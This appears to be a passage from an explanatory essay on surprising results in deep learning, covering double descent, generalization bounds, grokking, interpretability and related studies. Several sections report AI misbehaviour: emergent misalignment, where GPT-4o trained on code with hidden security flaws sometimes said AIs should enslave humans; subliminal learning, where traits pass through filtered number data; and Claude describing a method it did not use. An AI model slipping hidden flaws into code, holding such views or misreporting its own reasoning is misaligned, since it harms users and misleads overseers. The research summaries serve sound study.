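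Hinton demonstrated the idea in 1986 with a small network that learned about two families, one English and one Italian. The relationships among the 24 people, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts of the form "this person's aunt is that person". He trained the network on 100 of them, and it then correctly answered the other four. It did this without the rules a programmer working with symbols might have given it, such as that a father's sister is an aunt. Some of its units had come to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, although the training data didn't label either.

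Language models have since worked without programmed rules on a far larger scale. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long criticized neural networks as theories of the mind, conceded part of the point in a debate published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He wrote that these systems had refuted common intuitions about what a huge network could do, and added, "I'll admit that they refuted mine".

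He didn't change his mind about how people think. He pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about half a trillion words, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. A machine can perform well without working like a person, just as an aeroplane can outfly a bird without working like one. He still thought intelligence was a collection of mechanisms, and he expected AI to bring "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose superintelligence.

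Pinker's claim that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles was out of date within about a year, when people were using its successors for both. But his argument about children doesn't depend on what machines can do, and later models don't refute it, since they train on even more text.

Newell and Simon were wrong that a machine must be built out of symbols to be intelligent, but symbols are still very useful to machines built differently. Language models do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps, and they use calculators and proof checkers, which follow explicit rules. Newell and Simon's claim is the clearest case here of a mistaken belief about principles, and experts held it as well as laypeople. But Hinton had rejected it before the large networks existed, so the alternative wasn't beyond human intuition.

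### A surprise that researchers measured

It is easy to call a result surprising or obvious after an experiment. In one recent case, the researchers asked people beforehand. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. In each example, a user asked for help with a simple program, and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. When asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

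The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for producing interesting behaviour. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate that *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points to on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Before publishing, the researchers gave other AI researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reported that the respondents did not expect the real results. He later told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that it was only "a little survey", and that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. The survey is useful evidence, but not a precise measurement of expert opinion.

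When the paper appeared, some readers said the result was obvious, since the team had trained the model to harm its users. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that most of them had expected it. The survey supports his doubt, as do the introspection experiments, in which people confidently misreported what had been in their minds moments earlier.

### Whether the surprise was about a principle

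The surprised researchers had apparently assumed that narrow training has narrow effects. Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, offers a simple explanation for the broader effects. A helpful assistant is unlikely to slip flaws into a beginner's program, but a malicious one might well. Each training example therefore makes the network slightly more like a malicious assistant, and none rewards it for behaving well on other tasks.

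A control experiment supports this. Training on insecure code caused almost no misbehaviour when the users in the examples had asked for it and given a reason. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect, and it mattered whether providing it betrayed the user.

If Evans is right, the result contradicts what researchers believed about training but fits what most people believe about character. People who learned that a locksmith had secretly fitted faulty locks would distrust him about other things too, so here folk psychology would have been a better guide than technical experience.

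Other researchers doubt this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 questions that people might ask a chatbot. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the network's representation of each question was from its average representation of the training examples. The closer a question was, the worse the network's later answers to it tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of network and training data. Networks that had only been told to act evil showed no such pattern, which suggests that the harmful training had not simply given the trained networks an evil character.

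These correlations are between averages for groups of up to 20 questions, so they overstate how well anyone could predict a single answer. They also help predict which questions the harmful training will affect most, which is easier than foreseeing that it would have broad effects at all. Still, they suggest the familiar principle that learning spreads most to things that resemble what was learned.

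The effect is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 other models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most of the affected cases, they could prevent it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an apparent cure that turned out to depend largely on the length of the example answers. An effect this sensitive to details is unlikely to be a general principle itself, though it may follow from one.

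### Experts predicting AI experiments

Other comparisons of forecasts with results mostly concern speed or usefulness. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely it was that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on the subject gave an average of 8.6%, and forecasters with outstanding records gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups badly misjudged the timing, but we can't infer from this whether they misunderstood how mathematical reasoning works.

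Programmers also misjudged their own work in a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. Machine learning researchers predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The programmers instead took 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about their effect in 2026.

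A test by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, also from 2025, comes closer to testing intuitions about principles. They took pairs of competing ideas from recent AI papers, such as two methods for the same task, and asked 25 experts which had worked better. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, while a language model the researchers had trained for the purpose was right 64.4%.

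The experts scored almost exactly 50%, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. If they had shared a strong but mistaken intuition about what makes learning work, they would have kept choosing the losing idea and scored well below that. Their score suggests that they had no reliable intuition for a theory to contradict, at least about choices this fine-grained.

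## Whether surprising results in deep learning need new principles

For decades, many AI researchers firmly expected that a model with far more parameters than it needs would overfit. Large neural networks repeatedly turned out not to, and in 2016 a widely read paper argued that researchers had to rethink generalization. If that is right, it strongly supports the revision view, because experts were wrong about a general fact of learning. Others think the results surprised only people who had overlooked older theory.

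### Why researchers expected large models to overfit

Someone who guesses ten coin tosses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If 1,024 people guess, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten is about 63%, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the eleventh toss correctly. Training resembles picking out that person, because it selects a model that fits the training data from many possible models. The more models there are to choose from, the weaker a perfect score on the training data is as evidence that the chosen model will do well on new data.

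Statistical learning theory makes this precise. The functions that a learner could end up with are its model class, and the capacity of the class is roughly how well it can fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can divide three points on a page into two groups in all eight ways, as long as the points don't lie in a row. No four points allow all 16 ways, so lines have a capacity of 3.

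Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the central result in 1971. If a class of models has finite capacity, with enough data every model's training error is probably close to its error on new data. Classes with lower capacity need less data. Capacity usually grows with the number of parameters, but not always. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, but infinite capacity, because a fast enough wave can separate any number of suitably placed points.

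A class of models can also be too small to contain a good one. Textbooks therefore drew test error, a model's error on new data, as a U-shaped curve. It falls as added parameters let the model learn real patterns, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

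### Networks that can memorize nonsense

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then gave every training image a random label, so that a cat might count as a truck, and trained the same networks again. There was now nothing to learn that could help with other pictures, so they expected training to fail or slow down a lot. To their surprise, it took only slightly longer and succeeded almost completely:

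| Network | Parameters | Real labels: accuracy on new images | Random labels: accuracy on training images | Random labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 51% | 99.3% | 11% |

Guessing would get 10% right. All three networks also fitted the real labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new photographs differed greatly. Of the three, only Inception and AlexNet are designed for images. Neither the training score nor the number of parameters explains why Inception did so much better.

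The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. A bigger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could also memorize labels for images of pure noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks memorized the wrong labels but still learned from the right ones, and accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of random labels grew.

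Training can fit networks to random labels, which no function in a small, simple subset would do. The old expectation therefore can't be defended by arguing that training only ever reaches such a subset of the vast number of functions a network can represent. The networks also generalize without regularization, which means extra measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Removing it lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy on new images from 78% to 60%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

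These results contradict a rule of thumb that people had based on a theorem, but they don't contradict any theorem. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that low capacity guarantees a small gap between training error and true error, whatever the source of the data. A high-capacity learner has no such guarantee, but it may still do well on the data it encounters.

The old approach does have a serious limit, though. Suppose that some labels are unpredictable, so even the best possible model is wrong 10% of the time. A model that fits its training data perfectly then has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 10%, so the gap between the two is at least 10 percentage points, however much data there is. Nobody can therefore explain why such a model works well by proving that the gap is tiny.

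### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues looked at what happens to the right of the U. They fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits by adding up N random wavy functions in adjustable amounts, much like the curve-fitting example with 15, 18 and 40 functions. As N grew, test error fell and then rose, as expected from the textbooks. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough functions to fit every example and classified new digits no better than chance. With more functions, the error fell again, eventually to below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent.

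They found the same shape in a small neural network trained on 4,000 images of digits. The network had ten outputs for each image, one per digit, so it had to match 40,000 numbers, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters. Random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, also showed the pattern.

Their explanation involves the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. When many choices of weights fit the data exactly, the method picks the one with the smallest norm, which tends to give a smoother curve. Extra functions make smaller norms possible. For example, a single weight that has to equal 1 has a norm of 1, but 100 weights that only have to add up to 1 can each be 0.01, which gives a norm of 0.1. In one of their examples, the weights for a curve through ten points had a norm of about 695 with 40 functions but only 159 with 4,000, and the second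 curve was visibly smoother.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in the kinds of network then in use. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels made wrong, and test error fell, rose and fell again as width increased. Test error could also follow this pattern during the training of a single large network, so that longer training first caused overfitting and then reversed it.

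Training on more data sometimes made networks perform worse. Networks of a certain size translated German into English less well after training on 18,000 sentences than after training on 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error tends to peak when this number is close to the number of training examples. Adding examples can therefore increase test error by bringing the two numbers closer together. They suggest that at the peak there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and that fitting a few wrong labels ruins the model everywhere else.

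The peak was largest when the labels contained mistakes. With clean labels it often shrank to a plateau, although it remained in some experiments.

*Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), a blog post about the work, fitted noisy points from a cubic curve with a polynomial of degree 1,000. The polynomial passed through every point and still followed the cubic closely. A reader noticed that this depended on how the polynomial was written. Its high-degree building blocks were smaller than its low-degree ones and needed larger weights, so a method favouring small weights would avoid them. When the reader rescaled the blocks to equal size, the polynomial overfitted badly. The authors agreed that the choice mattered, but pointed out that the new curve was still fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes. The 1,000 parameters were not enough for a good fit without a suitable inductive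 bias, which the authors had introduced unintentionally through their choice of building blocks.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of these effects is special to neural networks or needs a new theory. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term:

total loss = error on the data + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

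where γ is greater than 1 and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights on x, x² and so on. If γ is 2, a weight of 1 costs 2 on x but 1,024 on x¹⁰. The polynomial therefore uses high powers only when the data require them. It fits a straight line with a straight line and a complicated curve with a complicated curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Anyone who thinks that Zhang's networks require us to rethink generalization should say the same of this polynomial.

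Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. A soft bias allows every solution but favors some over others, whereas a hard bias rules some out, for instance by allowing only straight lines. A flexible model with a soft bias can therefore still behave like a simple one when the data are simple.

Double descent appears in ordinary linear regression, where mathematicians can calculate it. Suppose there are n noisy observations and p features, whose values are independent and normally distributed, and that we choose the smallest weights that fit as well as possible. On average, the noise in the observations increases the squared error on new cases by the following multiple of its own variance:

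p ÷ (n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1

n ÷ (p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1

With 100 observations, this gives:

| Features | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

From 99 to 101 features, the expected error is infinite. The table leaves out the error from patterns the model misses, and that error determines whether the second descent ends below the first. But the peak, which looked so strange in neural networks, follows from a calculation about linear regression.

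The effect isn't new, either. Wilson traces it to work by the physicist Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. In 1995, David MacKay wrote that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. They didn't worry about overfitting because they gave every possible solution a weight before seeing the data, which introduced a soft bias. Large networks were therefore counterintuitive to some experts but not to others.

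### A guarantee for models that compress well

Wilson also offers a theorem that, unlike the capacity theory, doesn't penalize a learner for being able to fit noise. Before seeing the data, give every possible model a weight P, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

for every model at once, where n is the number of training examples and P is the weight of the model in question.

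The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. By a standard result about averages, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If we allow each model a chance of failure δP, where P is its weight, then setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δP and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. The weights add up to at most 1, so the chance that at least one model's true error exceeds its limit is at most δ, however the training procedure chooses among the models.

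One option is to give a model that compresses to b bits a weight P of 2^−b, as in Solomonoff induction. Suppose there are a million training examples and δ is 0.05, so the guarantee holds with 95% probability. For a model that compresses to 80,000 bits, ln(1/P) is about 55,452 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by two million and taking the square root gives 0.17, so if the model makes no mistakes in training, it will be wrong on at most 17% of new cases. For a model that needs a million bits, the same calculation gives 0.59, which is not a useful guarantee on a yes-or-no question because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

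The formula also separates real learning from memorization. With ten categories, it takes about 3.3 bits to record one random label. A network that has memorized n random labels must contain them in some form, so it will almost certainly not compress to much less than 3.3n bits. The square root is then about 1.07 for any n, which makes the guarantee worthless because no error rate can exceed 100%. A network that has learned the real labels may compress much further. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple. Wilson proposes their compressed size.

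The 17% guarantee requires drastic compression, to about 0.08 bits per training example. The small Inception network has 1.6 million parameters, and storing each one in the usual 32 bits would take about 53 million bits, or over 1,000 for every training image in CIFAR-10. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, whose work Wilson cites, nevertheless reached a similar guarantee with a refined version of the theorem. They proved with at least 95% confidence that a particular network with millions of parameters would misclassify no more than 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

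### What the older theory leaves unexplained

Once researchers have trained and compressed a network, they can use the theorem to prove that it will do well on new data. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will produce a compressible network that fits photographs of cats.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* draws a related distinction between the old and new explanations. The classical guarantee covers a whole class of models, and if the class is small, it holds even when every model in it is complicated. In the newer explanations, the learner picks a simple model from a huge class, which helps only if simple models suit the data. They might suit it because the world is simple in the right way, or because people collect and sort data in ways that make simple patterns available. The bias towards simple models may also suit only some subjects. The paper cites work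 by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias in a common type of network was close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data.

Researchers also disagree about where networks get their bias. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), people generally credit the training algorithm. Wilson doubts that it is the main cause. He cites experiments in which researchers picked parameters at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way, which suggests that most parameter settings that fit the data also generalize well, so training is unlikely to find one that doesn't. But guessing parameters is too slow for all but small problems, so the experiments are weaker evidence about large networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem biased toward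 more compressible solutions.

He thinks neural networks are unusual in other ways, above all in learning their own representations. In the curve-fitting example, someone chose the wavy functions in advance and the learner only adjusted how much of each to use. A neural network adjusts the functions as well. In symbols, an ordinary linear model computes w·φ(x) with a fixed φ, while a network computes w·φ(x, v) and learns both w and v.

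This lets a network learn which things count as similar. Suppose the task is to estimate how far a face in a photograph has turned. Photographs of two different people at the same angle may have few matching pixels, but they can produce nearly the same activity inside a trained network. The network can then recognize a 60-degree turn after seeing only very different angles, while a method that compares pixels would need examples close to 60 degrees.

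Wilson's second example is that the same kind of network can handle many kinds of data. Researchers used to build different models for pictures, speech and tables, but one design, the transformer, now works well for nearly everything. A language model trained only on text can even make competitive forecasts of a series of measurements given to it as text.

His third example concerns training a network twice from different random starting points, which produces two different sets of parameters. A simple curved path often joins the two sets, with almost no training error anywhere along it, even though networks at different points on the path give different answers to new questions. This was surprising because researchers used to think that a region of higher training error separated the two.

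Wilson calls the three features only relatively distinctive because other methods share all of them to some extent. But the features are better candidates for new principles than double descent is. The old theorem can certify a network that has learned a good measure of similarity between faces, but it doesn't explain how training produced that measure.

### Which puzzles deserve an explanation

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, think researchers spend too much effort on curiosities such as double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis. In grokking, a network begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well by itself. By their count, 389 papers at three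 major conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one of these topics.

They argue that these effects rarely matter outside the laboratory. Double descent mostly disappears with ordinary regularization, and it generally doesn't show up in studies of how large language models improve with size. Wilson adds that many language models don't have more parameters than data. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but trained on even more words. The puzzle behind calls for a new theory of generalization may therefore have little to do with the systems that now attract the most attention.

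Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using such effects to test broad theories, and object to explanations that fit only one effect. They also want researchers to state their predictions in advance and compare rival explanations directly. But they judge value mainly by practical use, which is a poor guide to principles. The error in Mercury's predicted orbit, for example, had no practical importance but was evidence against Newton's theory. Double descent has had a more modest benefit of this kind, by showing that the number of parameters is a bad measure of complexity.

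### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The effect generally disappeared if the student and teacher started as different models.

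This sounds almost occult, but the researchers gave a short mathematical explanation for a closely related case. Suppose training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount d from a starting point that it shares with the student. Here d is a list with one number for each parameter. For any input, let g be the list that shows how much the output changes when each parameter increases slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to imitate the teacher on that input, its parameters move by

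η(g·d)g

where η is the step size. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by d in the same way, which gives

η(g·d)²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student in the teacher's direction or doesn't move it along that direction.

In a network with two parameters, if the teacher has moved by d = (1, 2) and g is (1, −1), then g·d is −1 and the student moves in the direction (−1, 1). Its first parameter moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but its step as a whole still has a positive component along the teacher's, since −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1. The argument requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, because otherwise g·d would not describe the difference between their outputs. This is consistent with the failure with unrelated models.

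Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network. They trained a student only on images of pure noise, to imitate a trained teacher's extra outputs, which did not stand for any digit. The student could then recognize more than half of the handwritten digits it was shown.

Subliminal learning is thus a startling result whose explanation uses only gradient descent, as people on the continuity view would expect. But the proof covers only one small step and doesn't predict the size of the effect. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the researchers gave that teacher an instruction instead of changing its parameters.

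*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA adjusts a large network by training relatively few numbers. It leaves each large table of weights unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two narrow tables, whose width is called the rank. At rank 8, adjusting a 1,000 by 1,000 table means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In the open models tested, a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way.

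It also depended on irrelevant text. Alibaba's Qwen model normally receives an opening instruction that includes its name. A student trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given this instruction, but in only 13% without it. The learned preference was concentrated in how the network processed the word "Qwen", which had appeared in every training example.

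The paper's title claims more than its experiments show. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation on those models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues' results also don't conflict with the proof, since the effect it guarantees may be too weak to notice. The best reading at present is that the direction of the effect follows from a general fact about shared parameters, while its striking size in these experiments depends heavily on a particular technique.

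### Rewards that carry no information

Another surprise from 2025 has held up less well. Rulin Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. In this method, a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, a standard test, by 29 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21 points, and rewarding wrong answers by 24.

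If this were generally true, it would overturn the basic belief that learning requires feedback with information about what is right. But Shao and colleagues reported in the same paper that random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families, such as Meta's Llama. They suggested that the training had strengthened Qwen's existing and useful tendency to solve problems by writing out computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. The share of such answers rose from about 65% to over 90% during training. Random rewards could have this effect because the algorithm limits how far each step can change an answer's probability, and this limit happens to favour what the model already does most.

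Mingqi Wu and colleagues soon found that much of MATH-500 was probably in Qwen's original training data, so a higher score might only mean that the model had become better at recalling answers. When given the first 60% of each question, Qwen completed the rest word for word in about 55% of cases, compared with about 4% for Llama. Qwen could not do this at all for a test that appeared after its release. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random ones did not.

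### What a surprise is evidence of

A surprising result in deep learning may fit known principles, require new ones, or be a mistake. Physics has examples of each. Newton's law of gravity could account for the odd orbit of Uranus, but Mercury's orbit required a new theory, general relativity. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, the cause was a measurement error.

Researchers can often tell these apart by changing the conditions. A result that disappears with another family of models or new questions, as the gains from random rewards did, is probably an artefact. If a result also appears in a system simple enough to analyse mathematically, as double descent does, the principle behind it may have been available for decades. The intuitions of experts who expected otherwise were still wrong, but such a result isn't evidence that intelligence follows new principles.

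A new principle would have to explain an effect that appears in many systems and existing theory doesn't predict. The strongest candidate among the effects described here is the ability of neural networks to learn useful representations in almost any subject. Most researchers no longer find this surprising because they see it every day, but they still can't derive it from anything simpler.

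## What trained networks do inside

Nobody can yet derive what a network will learn, but researchers can examine a trained network, and in a few cases they have worked out the algorithm it runs. If the revision view is right, such algorithms should look strange, and if the patchwork view is right, different networks should have little in common.

### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, so 10 + 4 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The network received the numbers as arbitrary labels that did not indicate their order. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

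The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, which looked like ordinary overfitting. But training continued, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This kind of late improvement is called grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the network, they found that it was doing trigonometry. The method is easiest to follow with small numbers, such as 5 + 4 modulo 7:

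1. Turn each number into an angle. Seven numbers divide a circle into seven equal steps, so 5 becomes 5/7 of a full turn and 4 becomes 4/7.
2. Add the angles. The total is 9/7 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 2/7.
3. Compare the total with every possible answer c, using the score cos(2π(9 − c)/7). The score is 1 if the two directions match and falls as they move apart.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
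|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is correct. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with identities that many people learn at school, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With 113 numbers on one circle, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up the scores. In the small example, a second circle could have steps of 2/7 of a turn and a third, steps of 3/7. The correct answer scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 3, while every wrong answer totals −0.5. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, on which the numbers from 0 to 112 went round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times.

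The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Scores calculated from the five circles explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Deleting the five corresponding frequencies from the network made it perform no better than chance, while deleting the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

The researchers also explained the grokking. The network first memorized the training pairs. It then gradually built the circular mechanism, while the memorized answers still interfered on new pairs. Training also penalized large weights, and this penalty eventually removed the memorized answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in this last phase, though the mechanism had been developing for thousands of steps. Without that kind of penalty, grokking did not occur.

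### Clocks and pizzas

A slightly different network may solve the same problem in another way. Transformers use a component called attention to set how strongly one part of the input affects another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input, and trained the network to add modulo 59. The network still placed the numbers on circles, but it took the point halfway between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles.

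A clock face shows why this works. On a clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 2. The same is true of 12 and 4. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their halfway point lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs that add up to 4 therefore have their halfway points on the line from 2 to 8. Pairs that add up to 5 have theirs on the line from half past two to half past eight. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which line the halfway point is closest to. These lines run through the middle of narrow slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the pizza and the earlier one the clock.

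The pizza method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. Using several circles helps because different pairs are opposite each other on each one. When the researchers left the network with only one circle, it got 33% of the sums right, but with three it got 91%.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' components. Adding angles involves multiplying two numbers, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the network's simple units compute easily. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. These results are evidence against the idea that each task has one natural algorithm that every network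 will find.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) looked for a single algorithm behind this variety in networks trained on modular addition and related tasks, such as combining two ways of shuffling a list. It proposed one that generalized the clock. But Stander and colleagues later found a different mechanism in networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to an old result called the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when you divide it by 7, and a remainder of 10 when you divide it by 13. Each remainder gives you a list of candidates, and only the number 10 is on both lists. According to the paper, each unit in the network similarly responds to a set of candidate answers,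 though the sets have blurred edges, and they overlap most at the correct answer. Clocks and pizzas are two ways of producing these sets.

A unification like this is of little use unless it makes predictions, because any two methods for the same task look alike if described vaguely enough. This one predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, so a network that adds modulo 10,000 should need only about twice as many as one that adds modulo 100. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of several designs, though the simplest ones use every possible circle. Clocks and pizzas therefore seem to be variants of one algorithm, at least for this task.

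### How a language model adds

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which circles like a clock hand while moving steadily in one direction. They propose that the models add by applying the clock algorithm to this helix.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at the same time. One path produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorized table of one-digit sums to get the last digit of the answer, 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

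When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. They had found no such procedure when they traced the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, and that it learned the explanations by imitating its training text. Nisbett and Wilson found that people asked to explain their choices also tend to give a standard account.

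The part of the model that adds 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It becomes active when the model has to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A pure patchwork of tricks would have separate machinery for citations and sums. The one-digit sums themselves are still memorized, though, as they are for people.

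Other mechanisms in the same model look quite familiar. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represents Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. The model also sometimes plans its rhymes. In one poem, the word "rabbit" was already active before the line began, and it influenced the words leading up to it. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half the poems they studied, though they had expected the model to improvise until it reached the end of a line.

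These examples probably make the model look more human than it is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They also explain each mechanism by labeling its parts with human concepts, such as "Texas". A mechanism that matched no human concept would be hard to label and might remain unexplained.

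### More features than neurons

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it difficult to interpret. According to Lindsey and colleagues, one likely reason is superposition, which means that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons. It does this by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons instead of giving it a neuron of its own.

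Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Give three features the patterns

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

which point in three evenly spaced directions. If several features are present, the network adds their patterns. To test for a feature, multiply the activity of each neuron by the matching number in the feature's pattern, add the results and treat anything negative as zero. If only A is present, the tests give 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the answer is exactly right. If A and B are both present, the tests give 0.5 for each of them and −1 for C, which is still right but fainter. If all three are present, their patterns cancel out and the network can't tell them from nothing. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. This is normally true of text, since hardly any sentence is about tax law, beetles and Portuguese grammar.

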